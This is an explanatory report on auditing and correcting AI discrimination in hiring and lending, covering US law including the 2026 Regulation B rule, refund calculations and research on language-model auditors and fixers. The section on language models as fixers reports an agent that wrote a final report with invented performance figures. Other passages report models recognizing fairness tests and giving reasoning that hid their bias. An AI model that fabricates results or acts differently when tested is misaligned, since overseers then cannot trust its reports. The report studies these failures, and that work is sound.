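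Retention raises can also reopen a gap. Suppose the office in the worked example closes its gap, and then five of the 60 men get raises of $12,000 each for turning down outside offers. The men's average pay rises by $1,000, which brings back a third of the old gap. In a brief about the University of Oregon, the AAUP, an American professors' association, argued that universities can prevent this by reviewing colleagues' pay whenever they match an outside offer. With such a review, the office might find that some women do the same work as the five men and deserve a raise too.

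Minnesota's second settlement required the university to give raises, keep an up-to-date salary database and regularly assess faculty pay, according to a history by the University of Minnesota. With such a database, an employer can calculate the gap separately for starting salaries, annual raises, promotions and retention offers. If women start at the same pay as men but their annual raises are half a percentage point smaller, a 5% gap will return in about ten years, but the employer would see the difference in raises much sooner.

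## Correcting lending decisions

A bank that wrongly rejected 40 people can usually lend to all 40 without turning anyone else away, because the number of loans it can make isn't fixed. A bank that is short of money to lend, or that limits its expected losses, still has to choose among applicants, but it has more flexibility than an employer with 390 openings.

Lending algorithms can discriminate in the price of loans as well as in approvals. In one of the cases that Chien and colleagues collected, mortgage applicants allege that Navy Federal Credit Union's algorithm discriminated by race, refusing some of them loans and offering others worse terms. Correcting the gap between groups in either approvals or prices can widen the other gap. For example, if a lender starts approving riskier applicants from group B at high interest rates, the approval gap shrinks but the price gap grows.

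A loan can also harm the person who gets it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean et al., 2018) simulates lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. On average, a loan then helps only people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying it. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would require a chance of at least 80%. Lending to people between 67% and 80% would raise their scores on average but lose the lender money. If the lender also approved people with a 60% chance to equalize approval rates, their scores would fall by 15 points on average.

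Many lenders don't know their customers' race. US rules require mortgage lenders to ask for it but generally forbid other consumer lenders from asking, so an auditor of car or student loans usually has to infer it.

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally prohibited credit discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, recognized disparate impact from 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes the regulation. The CFPB's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and in force since July 21, removed the effects test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for it.

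The CFPB's main reason is the wording of ECOA. When the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, it stressed that law's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because those words describe an effect rather than a motive. ECOA only forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected trait. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports, but the CFPB thinks these can't supply wording that the statute lacks. The CFPB also shares the Justice Department's constitutional concern about race-based decisions made to avoid liability, and adds that lenders may avoid new methods that would widen access to credit.

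The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it worked on ECOA. The CFPB answers that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in that case. Other opponents told the CFPB that its constitutional concern applies poorly to lending, since approving one applicant doesn't take a loan from another. That is largely right, but a lender could still treat people differently by race to balance its numbers.

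The hardest precedent for the CFPB is the Supreme Court's holding, in the same 2015 case, that another section of the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. That section forbids discrimination in home loans "because of" race, and its main ban doesn't mention effects. The CFPB points out that the section also exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless unless neutral practices could be unlawful, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. The two laws do differ in this way, but the CFPB concedes that Congress added the exemption well after it wrote the ban.

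Courts will decide who is right, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little analysis of the text, that ECOA covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, arguing that the CFPB misread the Act, allowed only 32 days for comments and did not properly weigh costs and benefits. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, records that the CFPB had acknowledged that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second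 suit in Massachusetts on October 29. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing at that point.

### Limits on special purpose credit programs

The rule also restricts *special purpose credit programs*, which offer credit to people who have trouble getting it. Under the old regulation, a bank could limit a program to Black home buyers if it would probably have refused them or charged them more under its usual standards. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. They may still use age, religion, marital status or public assistance income, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise have failed to get credit because of that trait. Consumer advocates objected that no lender would sign a statement that it would otherwise break the law. The CFPB has since withdrawn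 its 2020 advice on setting up these programs, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports.

A bank that wants to correct its own past lending can still aim a program at certain neighborhoods or income levels, if people of every race can apply and the criteria are not a stand-in for race. Nonprofit lenders can still run programs for their members or for economically disadvantaged people. Court-ordered or agency-ordered programs for disadvantaged people also remain lawful under ECOA. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, suggests that banks with programs under consent orders ask their regulators whether they can rely on this exemption for ordered programs.

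Even a lawful program may draw scrutiny. In November 2026, several states wrote to Wells Fargo to oppose a federal housing department investigation of the bank's programs for households of color, according to *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### What still protects borrowers

The remaining law depends on the type of loan:

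| Type of credit | ECOA, as the CFPB reads it | Fair Housing Act | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages and home-equity loans | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment and disparate impact | Often both |
| Car loans, student loans and credit cards | Disparate treatment | Does not apply | Both in some states |

Disparate treatment still includes using a neutral criterion as a proxy, if the lender designed or applied it intending to favor or harm a group. A lender that learns from an audit that a feature predicts nothing except race, and keeps it anyway, gives a plaintiff evidence of intent.

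The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. On the day of the CFPB's rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, arguing that they push lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

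Lenders also have to think about the next administration. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that the time limit for ECOA claims is five years, so many lenders will probably keep their testing programs.

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models in its underwriting. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions.

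Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for its use of AI, set up internal controls, test its models for unfair results and report regularly to the attorney general. These process corrections do more for future applicants than for people Earnest had already refused or overcharged.

### Refunding excess interest

Suppose a lender charged someone 5.25% on a $20,000 loan over five years when the right rate was 5%. The monthly payment on a loan of *L* at monthly rate *r* over *n* months is

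*L* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>).

At 5% the payment is $377.42, and at 5.25% it is $379.72. The difference of $2.30 a month adds up to about $138 over 60 months.

If the lender finds the error after two years, the borrower has overpaid $55 and, because of the higher rate, still owes $29 more than they should. The lender has to return the $55, take $29 off the balance, and charge 5% for the remaining three years.

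An average gap of 0.25 points may hide very different losses. Suppose the lender lets its loan officers add a point to the rate that its model sets. They add it without a good reason for 400 of the 1,000 borrowers in group B (40%) and 450 of the 3,000 in group A (15%). Group B then pays 0.25 points more on average, but each borrower with the extra point loses $554 on a loan like the one above. The lender could calculate refunds in several ways:

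| Who gets a refund | Number and amount | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in group B, for the average gap | 1,000 × $138 | $138,000 |
| Everyone in group B who paid the extra point | 400 × $554 | $221,600 |
| Everyone who paid the extra point | 850 × $554 | $470,900 |

Paying the average gap gives money to 600 people who lost nothing and leaves the other 400 with a quarter of what they lost. Refunding everyone who paid the extra point costs the most, but the lender can do it without information about anyone's race. Discrimination law doesn't require the refunds to group A, although they make a lawsuit from that group less likely.

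For future loans, the lender can limit how much its officers can add to the interest rate. Halving the maximum would halve the gap if officers kept adding the full amount to the same loans, and banning additions would remove the gap. In 2015, Honda's American finance company agreed to lower the maximum that car dealers could add from 2.25 percentage points to 1.25 on loans of up to five years.

### Ally and inferred race

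Ally, a large car lender that rarely dealt with borrowers directly, made the best-known refund for this kind of discretion. A dealer sent Ally an application, and Ally set a minimum interest rate based on the credit risk. The dealer could then charge the customer a higher rate and earn more from the loan.

The CFPB and the Justice Department examined loans from April 2011 to December 2013. They had no record of the borrowers' race, so they estimated it from surnames and addresses. The method starts with census data on what share of the people with a given surname belong to each group, then adjusts for where the borrower lives:

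probability of group = (group's share of the surname × area's share of the group) / (sum of the same product for all groups).

Suppose half the people with a borrower's surname are Black and half are white, and the borrower's neighborhood is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the borrower is Black is then (0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%.

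Using these estimates, the agencies found that dealers had added 0.29 percentage points more for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, 0.20 more for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 more for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. This cost the average Black borrower more than $300 over the life of the loan, and the average borrower in the other two groups more than $200. In December 2013, Ally agreed to put $80 million into a fund for borrowers and pay $18 million in penalties. It also had to monitor dealers' pricing or stop letting dealers set the rate.

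The fund's administrator contacted possible victims in 2015. Borrowers whom the method rated very likely to belong to one of the three groups would get a check unless they opted out. Others had to confirm that they were eligible. In January 2016, the administrator sent checks to about 301,000 borrowers on 235,000 loans, an average of $340 per loan.

Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee objected that some white borrowers would receive money because nobody had verified their race. This must have happened to some extent. If 10,000 people who get automatic checks have an average 97% probability of belonging to the group, about 300 of them don't belong. A stricter cutoff would exclude more real victims. In a 2014 study for a lenders' association, Charles River Associates applied the method to mortgage borrowers whose race was known. With a cutoff of 80%, the method identified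 less than a quarter of the Black borrowers.

The misdirected payments don't show that the gap itself was false. If mistakes about race are unrelated to pricing, they make a gap look smaller:

measured gap = true gap × (*a* + *b* − 1),

where *a* is the share of people labeled Black who are Black and *b* is the share labeled white who are white. With a true gap of 0.30 points, *a* at 75% and *b* at 95%, the measured gap is 0.21. But surnames and addresses also reflect region and income, which may affect what dealers charge, so the mistakes may not be unrelated to pricing. The Charles River study argued that the gaps shrank once analysts accounted for differences such as location and whether the car was new.

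Inferred race is better for detecting discrimination than for deciding whom to compensate. A lender can ask borrowers to confirm their race before compensating them, or it can refund everyone who paid an unexplained markup.

Federal support for cases like Ally's has since disappeared. Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on dealer markups in 2018. The 2026 rule removed the legal theory behind the case from Regulation B, and the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover car loans. The rule doesn't forbid lenders from inferring race to test their own lending, but when lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they still could, it declined to give guidance.

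### Applicants the lender turned away

A refund doesn't help people who were denied a loan, but the lender can run their old applications through its corrected model and offer credit to those who pass. It needs to check that they can afford the loan now, but it should not hold the effects of its own refusal against them. Suppose someone had to borrow $20,000 elsewhere at 8% instead of 5%. Over five years that costs $1,686 more, about 12 times the loss from a quarter-point overcharge, and the higher payments may have weakened the person's finances. The lender can compensate the person for the extra interest already paid and refinance the remaining balance at 5%.

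Credit records may also need repair. US credit reports do not list rejections, but they can list the lender's inquiry and any payments a borrower missed because the lender charged too much. The lender can ask the credit bureaus to delete such entries. Otherwise they may lead other lenders to refuse the same person, even after a full refund.

None of these remedies helps people who never applied because the lender avoided their neighborhood, but the lender can fund new lending there. In 2016, BancorpSouth, a regional bank, settled with the CFPB and Justice Department, which had accused it of avoiding minority neighborhoods in Memphis and discriminating against Black applicants. The bank agreed to spend $4 million on loan subsidies in those neighborhoods and at least $800,000 on advertising, outreach, credit repair and other local programs. It also agreed to pay $2.78 million to Black customers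 it had wrongly refused or overcharged, and to let those it had refused apply again at a subsidized rate.

A neighborhood subsidy doesn't select borrowers by race, so it fits the 2026 rule better than a program for Black buyers would. But proving the original violation has become harder, because choices about where to locate branches and advertise no longer count as discouraging applicants under Regulation B. A new mortgage case would probably depend on the Fair Housing Act.

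### The search for a fairer model at Upstart

Upstart, an online lending platform, let an outside monitor look for less discriminatory versions of its model. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, had compared two made-up applicants who differed only in their university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the group's conclusions but later reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as monitor.

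The monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, with a gap large enough to justify searching for alternatives. It then identified models with smaller gaps, but Upstart was concerned about their accuracy. In the final report, the monitor recorded an impasse over whether these models would meet Upstart's legitimate business needs.

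The disagreement is partly about who should bear the cost of uncertainty. Suppose a lender expects to lose 5.0% of the money it lends with its current model and 5.1% with a fairer one, but each estimate could be wrong by 0.2 points. The monitor would treat the two losses as equal because its tolerance is based on that uncertainty. A lender with $1 billion in loans can reply that its best estimate is still an extra loss of $1 million. It could reduce the uncertainty by lending to a small random sample of the applicants whom only the fairer model would approve. The defaults in that sample would give both sides better evidence than new estimates from old data.

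### Regulation B's self-test privilege

A lender may be reluctant to look for discrimination if regulators and plaintiffs can use what it finds. In 1996 Congress created a privilege that protects the results of some *self-tests* from use in ECOA cases. The CFPB kept the privilege in the 2026 rule, with only a technical change of wording.

To qualify for the privilege, a test must be designed to check whether the lender complies with ECOA, and it must create information that the lender couldn't get from its existing records. Sending Black and white testers to ask about the same loan qualifies, but a regression on past loans does not, so the privilege leaves out many AI audits. A survey of borrowers' race can also qualify, and Regulation B exempts it from the usual ban on asking about race. The privilege protects only the results, so the lender may still have to disclose that it ran a test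 and how it did so.

To keep the privilege when the test shows that a violation probably happened, the lender must take corrective action that is reasonably likely to remedy both the cause and the effects. It has to identify the policy or practice responsible and assess how widely the harm spread. The official commentary on the regulation suggests offering credit to people the lender wrongly refused, compensating them, changing policies, and training or disciplining staff. The lender doesn't have to compensate testers, and taking corrective action is not an admission that it broke the law. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them in its own defense.

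Under the 2026 rule, a test that looks only for disparate impact may no longer qualify for the privilege, because on the CFPB's reading it doesn't check compliance with ECOA. A test for disparate treatment still checks compliance. If a survey identifies borrowers whom the lender probably overcharged because of their race, lowering the price of new loans would address only the cause. To keep the results privileged, the lender would also have to compensate those borrowers, unless their time to sue had run out.

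## Testing the correction and deciding what an AI may do alone

Suppose the hypothetical employer has compensated group B and switched to Model 2, which has the light fairness penalty. The employer chose this model partly for its impact ratio of 0.91 on last year's applications, so to show that the model works, it has to test it on a sample of people who applied after the change.

The employer should measure this sample as the original audit did, using the same definition of an applicant, treating missing group data the same way and following everyone to the same stage. In the stage-by-stage example, the ratio was 0.90 for the managers' decisions and 0.60 for the whole process. An employer that audited the whole process before the correction and only the managers' decisions afterwards could report an improvement from 0.60 to 0.90 even if nothing had changed.

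It should also choose a few other measures before it sees any results. Each group's selection rate would reveal levelling down, and the new hires' job performance would show whether the model now picks weaker candidates.

### How many applicants a retest needs

A measured ratio of 0.90 doesn't establish that the true ratio is above 0.80. The uncertainty is easiest to calculate for the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

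√((1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/(*n*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/(*n*<sub>B</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>)),

where *p* is a group's selection rate and *n* is its number of applicants. On this scale, 0.80 and 0.90 are ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.118 apart. Suppose the true ratio is 0.90 and the employer wants an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that it exceeds 0.80. The distance then has to be about 2.5 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.047.

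The table gives the sample this requires if group A has twice as many applicants as group B and 1,500 people apply each year.

| Selection rates of A and B | Applicants needed from A and B | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 54% | 1,060 and 530 | 13 months |
| 30% and 27% | 3,450 and 1,725 | 3½ years |
| 10% and 9% | 13,020 and 6,510 | 13 years |

The employer hires about 30% of group A, so it would need three and a half years. After one year, a measured ratio of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.07. But the employer could tell 0.90 from the old ratio of 0.60 after about 440 applicants, or three and a half months. So it could soon report that the correction had helped, but not yet that the process met the four-fifths rule.

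Running the old model on the same new applications, without using its output for decisions, can give a more precise comparison. Differences between this year's and last year's applicants then don't affect the result, though the comparison covers only the models' recommendations.

### Later stages, other groups and repeat tests

Two stages can each pass the four-fifths rule while the whole process fails it. Suppose the new model passes 60% of group A and 54% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. Managers then hire 50% of A's remaining candidates and 42% of B's, a ratio of 0.84. The overall hiring rates are 30% and 22.7%, a ratio of 0.76.

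A correction for one group can also fail to help another. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 language models and found that they favored female and Black candidates but penalized disabled candidates. The paper attributes part of this to alignment, the training meant to make models behave acceptably. An employer that checked only race and sex would miss the penalty for disability. It should test other groups too, adjusting for the number of tests.

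The employer should set the date of the next test in advance. If it checks every month and stops at the first good result, its chance of a false pass rises well above 5%. It should also retest whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or the job requirements. Gao and colleagues found that models favoring white-sounding names also tended to favor male ones, so replacing a model may shift several gaps at once.

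### Correcting decisions one at a time

Barach's method resets the protected traits and flags the decisions that change. Barach also tested simply reversing all the flagged decisions. In the census income data, the impact ratios were 0.078 for sex and 0.386 for race before the reversals, and 0.449 and 0.582 afterwards. In a second dataset, on criminal risk scores, the ratio for race rose from 0.645 to 0.703. All three ratios stayed below 0.80.

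Barach attributes the remaining gap to *proxy leakage*. The method resets sex, race and age but treats education and working hours as legitimate qualifications. Those qualifications also differ between the groups, so part of the gap remains in the new scores.

The census data are a limited stand-in for hiring. They record whether people earned over $50,000, and Barach trained the scoring model specially for the experiment, with sex, race and age among its inputs. In the data, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earned that much, a ratio of 0.36, so even a model that predicted everyone's income perfectly would fail the four-fifths rule.

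The figures also imply that most of the corrections would turn acceptances into rejections. The method flagged 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that would become acceptances, which leaves 7.1% changing the other way. Since the model originally accepted 12.8% of people, automatic correction would roughly halve the number accepted. Women's acceptance rate would rise from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while men's would fall from about 18% to 8%, so much of the gain in the ratio would come from accepting fewer men.

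Barach sends flagged cases to people because a faulty detector could harm the candidates it is meant to protect, and because someone has to examine the supposedly legitimate qualifications. Reviewers need more than the tool's explanation. In Barach's worked example, resetting the traits raised a rejected woman's score by 38.1 points, but the three factors in the explanation account for only 21.5 of those points. Reviewers can find half of the harmed people by reading the top 1% of the ranked decisions, but to find 80% they have to read 34% of all decisions. Even after this review, the employer still has to repair the model.

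### Language models as auditors

*A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) compared language models' assessments of Python code with human annotations. The models scored 86% to 88% for similarity in identifying bias and about 80% in explaining it. These scores are high enough for an auditor to use the models to suggest what to read first, but agreement with human annotators doesn't establish that a particular finding is right.

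Models can also run many paired tests, but the design of the test can mislead the auditor. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests, using job, credit and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. None of 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic gap after correction for multiple testing. Switching from rating candidates to ranking them did not detectably change the racial gap. But the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic effect.

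The models also usually recognized the usual kind of test. When researchers showed them one profile under four names and asked what the request was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the profiles also differed in quality, they did so only 2% of the time. An employer whose corrected model passes the usual test may therefore have learned little about how it treats real applicants.

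Vohra and Ravikiran checked their audit by planting gaps of known size. The audit measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect one of 0.10. One of their checks seemed to show a large racial gap, but the gap almost vanished when they compared the same applications. They recommend using several question formats, planting a known gap, and checking that each subsample contains comparable applications. An AI auditor can do all of this unsupervised if someone has specified the steps beforehand.

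An auditor should not rely on a model's account of its own decisions. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found that their decisions often did not match the reasons they gave. The study also found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did, and that choices between two résumés depended on which came first.

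### Language models as fixers

A correction that works in a simple test can fail in a realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four instructions telling models not to discriminate. These worked when the prompt contained little besides the task and the résumé. When the prompt also included a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates showed gaps of up to 12% in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and showed no sign of the bias. Removing names wasn't enough either, because models could infer race from a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black.

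Changing the models' internal activity held up better. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's internal activity separately for descriptions of Black and white candidates, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction representing race. Whenever the model read a résumé, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, and they did the same for gender. The remaining gaps were usually under 1% and always under 2.5%, and most models lost little general ability. But this method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial model usually lacks.

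AI agents that write their own fixes have a mixed record. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two agents to build a skin-cancer classifier that worked equally well across skin tones. More specific instructions led the agents to add fairness steps, but the results were no fairer. For the darkest skin, the classifiers were often close to guessing, and giving those images more weight could not fix that. In some runs, a software fault kept any classifier from working, but one of the agents still wrote a final report with invented performance figures.

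Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked models to write prediction programs for tasks such as assessing employees. The programs used sensitive traits such as race or sex as inputs in about 88% of cases, compared with about 59% when the models wrote simple if-then rules. The models were selective about which inputs they kept. For example, Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the sensitive traits but only 11% of deliberately useless inputs such as favorite color.

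*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested a system in which one agent reviewed code for bias and another repaired it. Bias over employment status survived every round because it worked through indirect logic that is hard to spot in code. The invented employer's penalty for breaks in employment could be just as hard for a reviewing agent to find. By contrast, Dai and Zhang (2025), in *FairAgent*, report significant gains from an agent that examines a dataset for bias and chooses a method to reduce it.

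Richter and colleagues ran their agents on OpenAI models from 2025, and Bui and colleagues tested mostly open models, so current agents may do much better. But even a good agent should not evaluate its own correction. The employer can use separate, ordinary code to calculate the results on data the agent never had access to.

### Dividing the work

Roy, Majumdar and Deb distinguish interpreting evidence from changing a rule. A screening model may judge whether someone's experience meets a job requirement, but only an authorized person may waive it. The same distinction applies to corrections.

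| Part of the correction | What an AI may do alone | What a named person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Calculate the effects of each option | Which aim to pursue |
| Model | Train and compare candidates | The purpose, the tolerated loss and the final choice |
| Legal basis | Collect laws and rulings, with dates | Whether the evidence justifies acting |
| Money | Draft totals and individual payments | Which formula to use and who pays |
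| Notice | Draft letters | Whom to tell, what and when |
| Urgent harm | Hold automatic rejections under a preset rule | Whether to restart the system, and any job offers |

Anyone with the data can check the AI's part by rerunning it. No calculation can settle the choices in the last column. For example, an AI can calculate that the employer owes $1.2 million for 40 missing hires or $1.8 million for 60, but choosing between the two amounts requires judging whether the number of jobs was really fixed.

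Under US law, the reason for a correction can also determine whether it is lawful, as *Ricci* established. A court can question a person under oath about what they knew and why they acted, but it can't question a model that way, and the model's written reasons may not match what produced its answer. A person also needs to decide whether to send notice, because a letter is hard to take back. For example, a lender that voluntarily discloses the results of a self-test can lose the privilege that protects those results.

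The software can hold rejections on its own, however, because doing so is urgent and easy to reverse. A person can set the trigger in advance, and the software can act on it at any hour.

Naming someone as responsible for a decision doesn't guarantee that they will exercise judgment. Roy, Majumdar and Deb cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. The person responsible should therefore see the main alternatives and the figures behind them, and write down a provisional view before reading the AI's recommendation.

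### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor or the employer?

The named person may work for the employer or for the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday rather than the employers that used its platform. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

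In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), a federal judge in California let a discrimination case against Workday go ahead. She reasoned that federal discrimination laws count an employer's agents as employers, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday. Judge Lin also said that an employer can't escape liability by handing such work to someone else. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim.

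On June 22, 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed. She held that a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under that law, even if its customer is not, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims.

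More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin to split it into individual cases and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and choose which features to use. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyze age because the data did not include it. It also points out that plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. That comparison is weak because people join such a lawsuit after being rejected, whatever the cause.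 The missing evidence about who received a score is a more serious problem for a group claim.

The rulings so far suggest that both the vendor and the employer may be held responsible for a correction. Only the vendor can repair a model that many employers share, but offering someone a job or changing how managers use the scores is up to the employer. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

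Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* advises employers to check their vendor contracts for warranties, the right to audit the software, and promises to cover each other's losses. A contract can settle which company ultimately pays, but it can't take away the claim of an applicant who never signed it. The hypothetical employer should also require its vendor to keep each applicant's scores and supply them on request.

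### A decision record that others can test

A useful record lets an outsider check the correction without trusting the employer's summary. This record builds on the evidence the employer saved before suspending its old model.

| What to record | How someone could test it |
|---|---|
| Counts behind every ratio, by job and date, including people with no group data | Recalculate the ratios |
| Suspected causes and all tests of them, including those that found nothing | Rerun the tests on the saved model |
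| The aim, the rejected options, and who decided | Question that person |
| The legal basis, its date, and the evidence available then | Compare it with the law on that date |
| The tolerated loss and the results of every candidate model | Look for a fairer model that qualified |
| The payment formula, its inputs, and totals under other formulas | Recalculate the total or one person's share |
| Each AI's version, prompt and output, and what people changed | Repeat the task and compare the results |
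| For each applicant, the features in use, the data, score and cutoff, and any human decision | Check whether software scored the person, and correct errors |
| The retest plan and every later result | Check that the plan came before the results |

A court or regulator may need the whole record, but a rejected applicant mainly needs their own entry, in plain language, and the name of someone who can correct it. If the software missed the applicant's license, a copy should be enough to get the application rescored.
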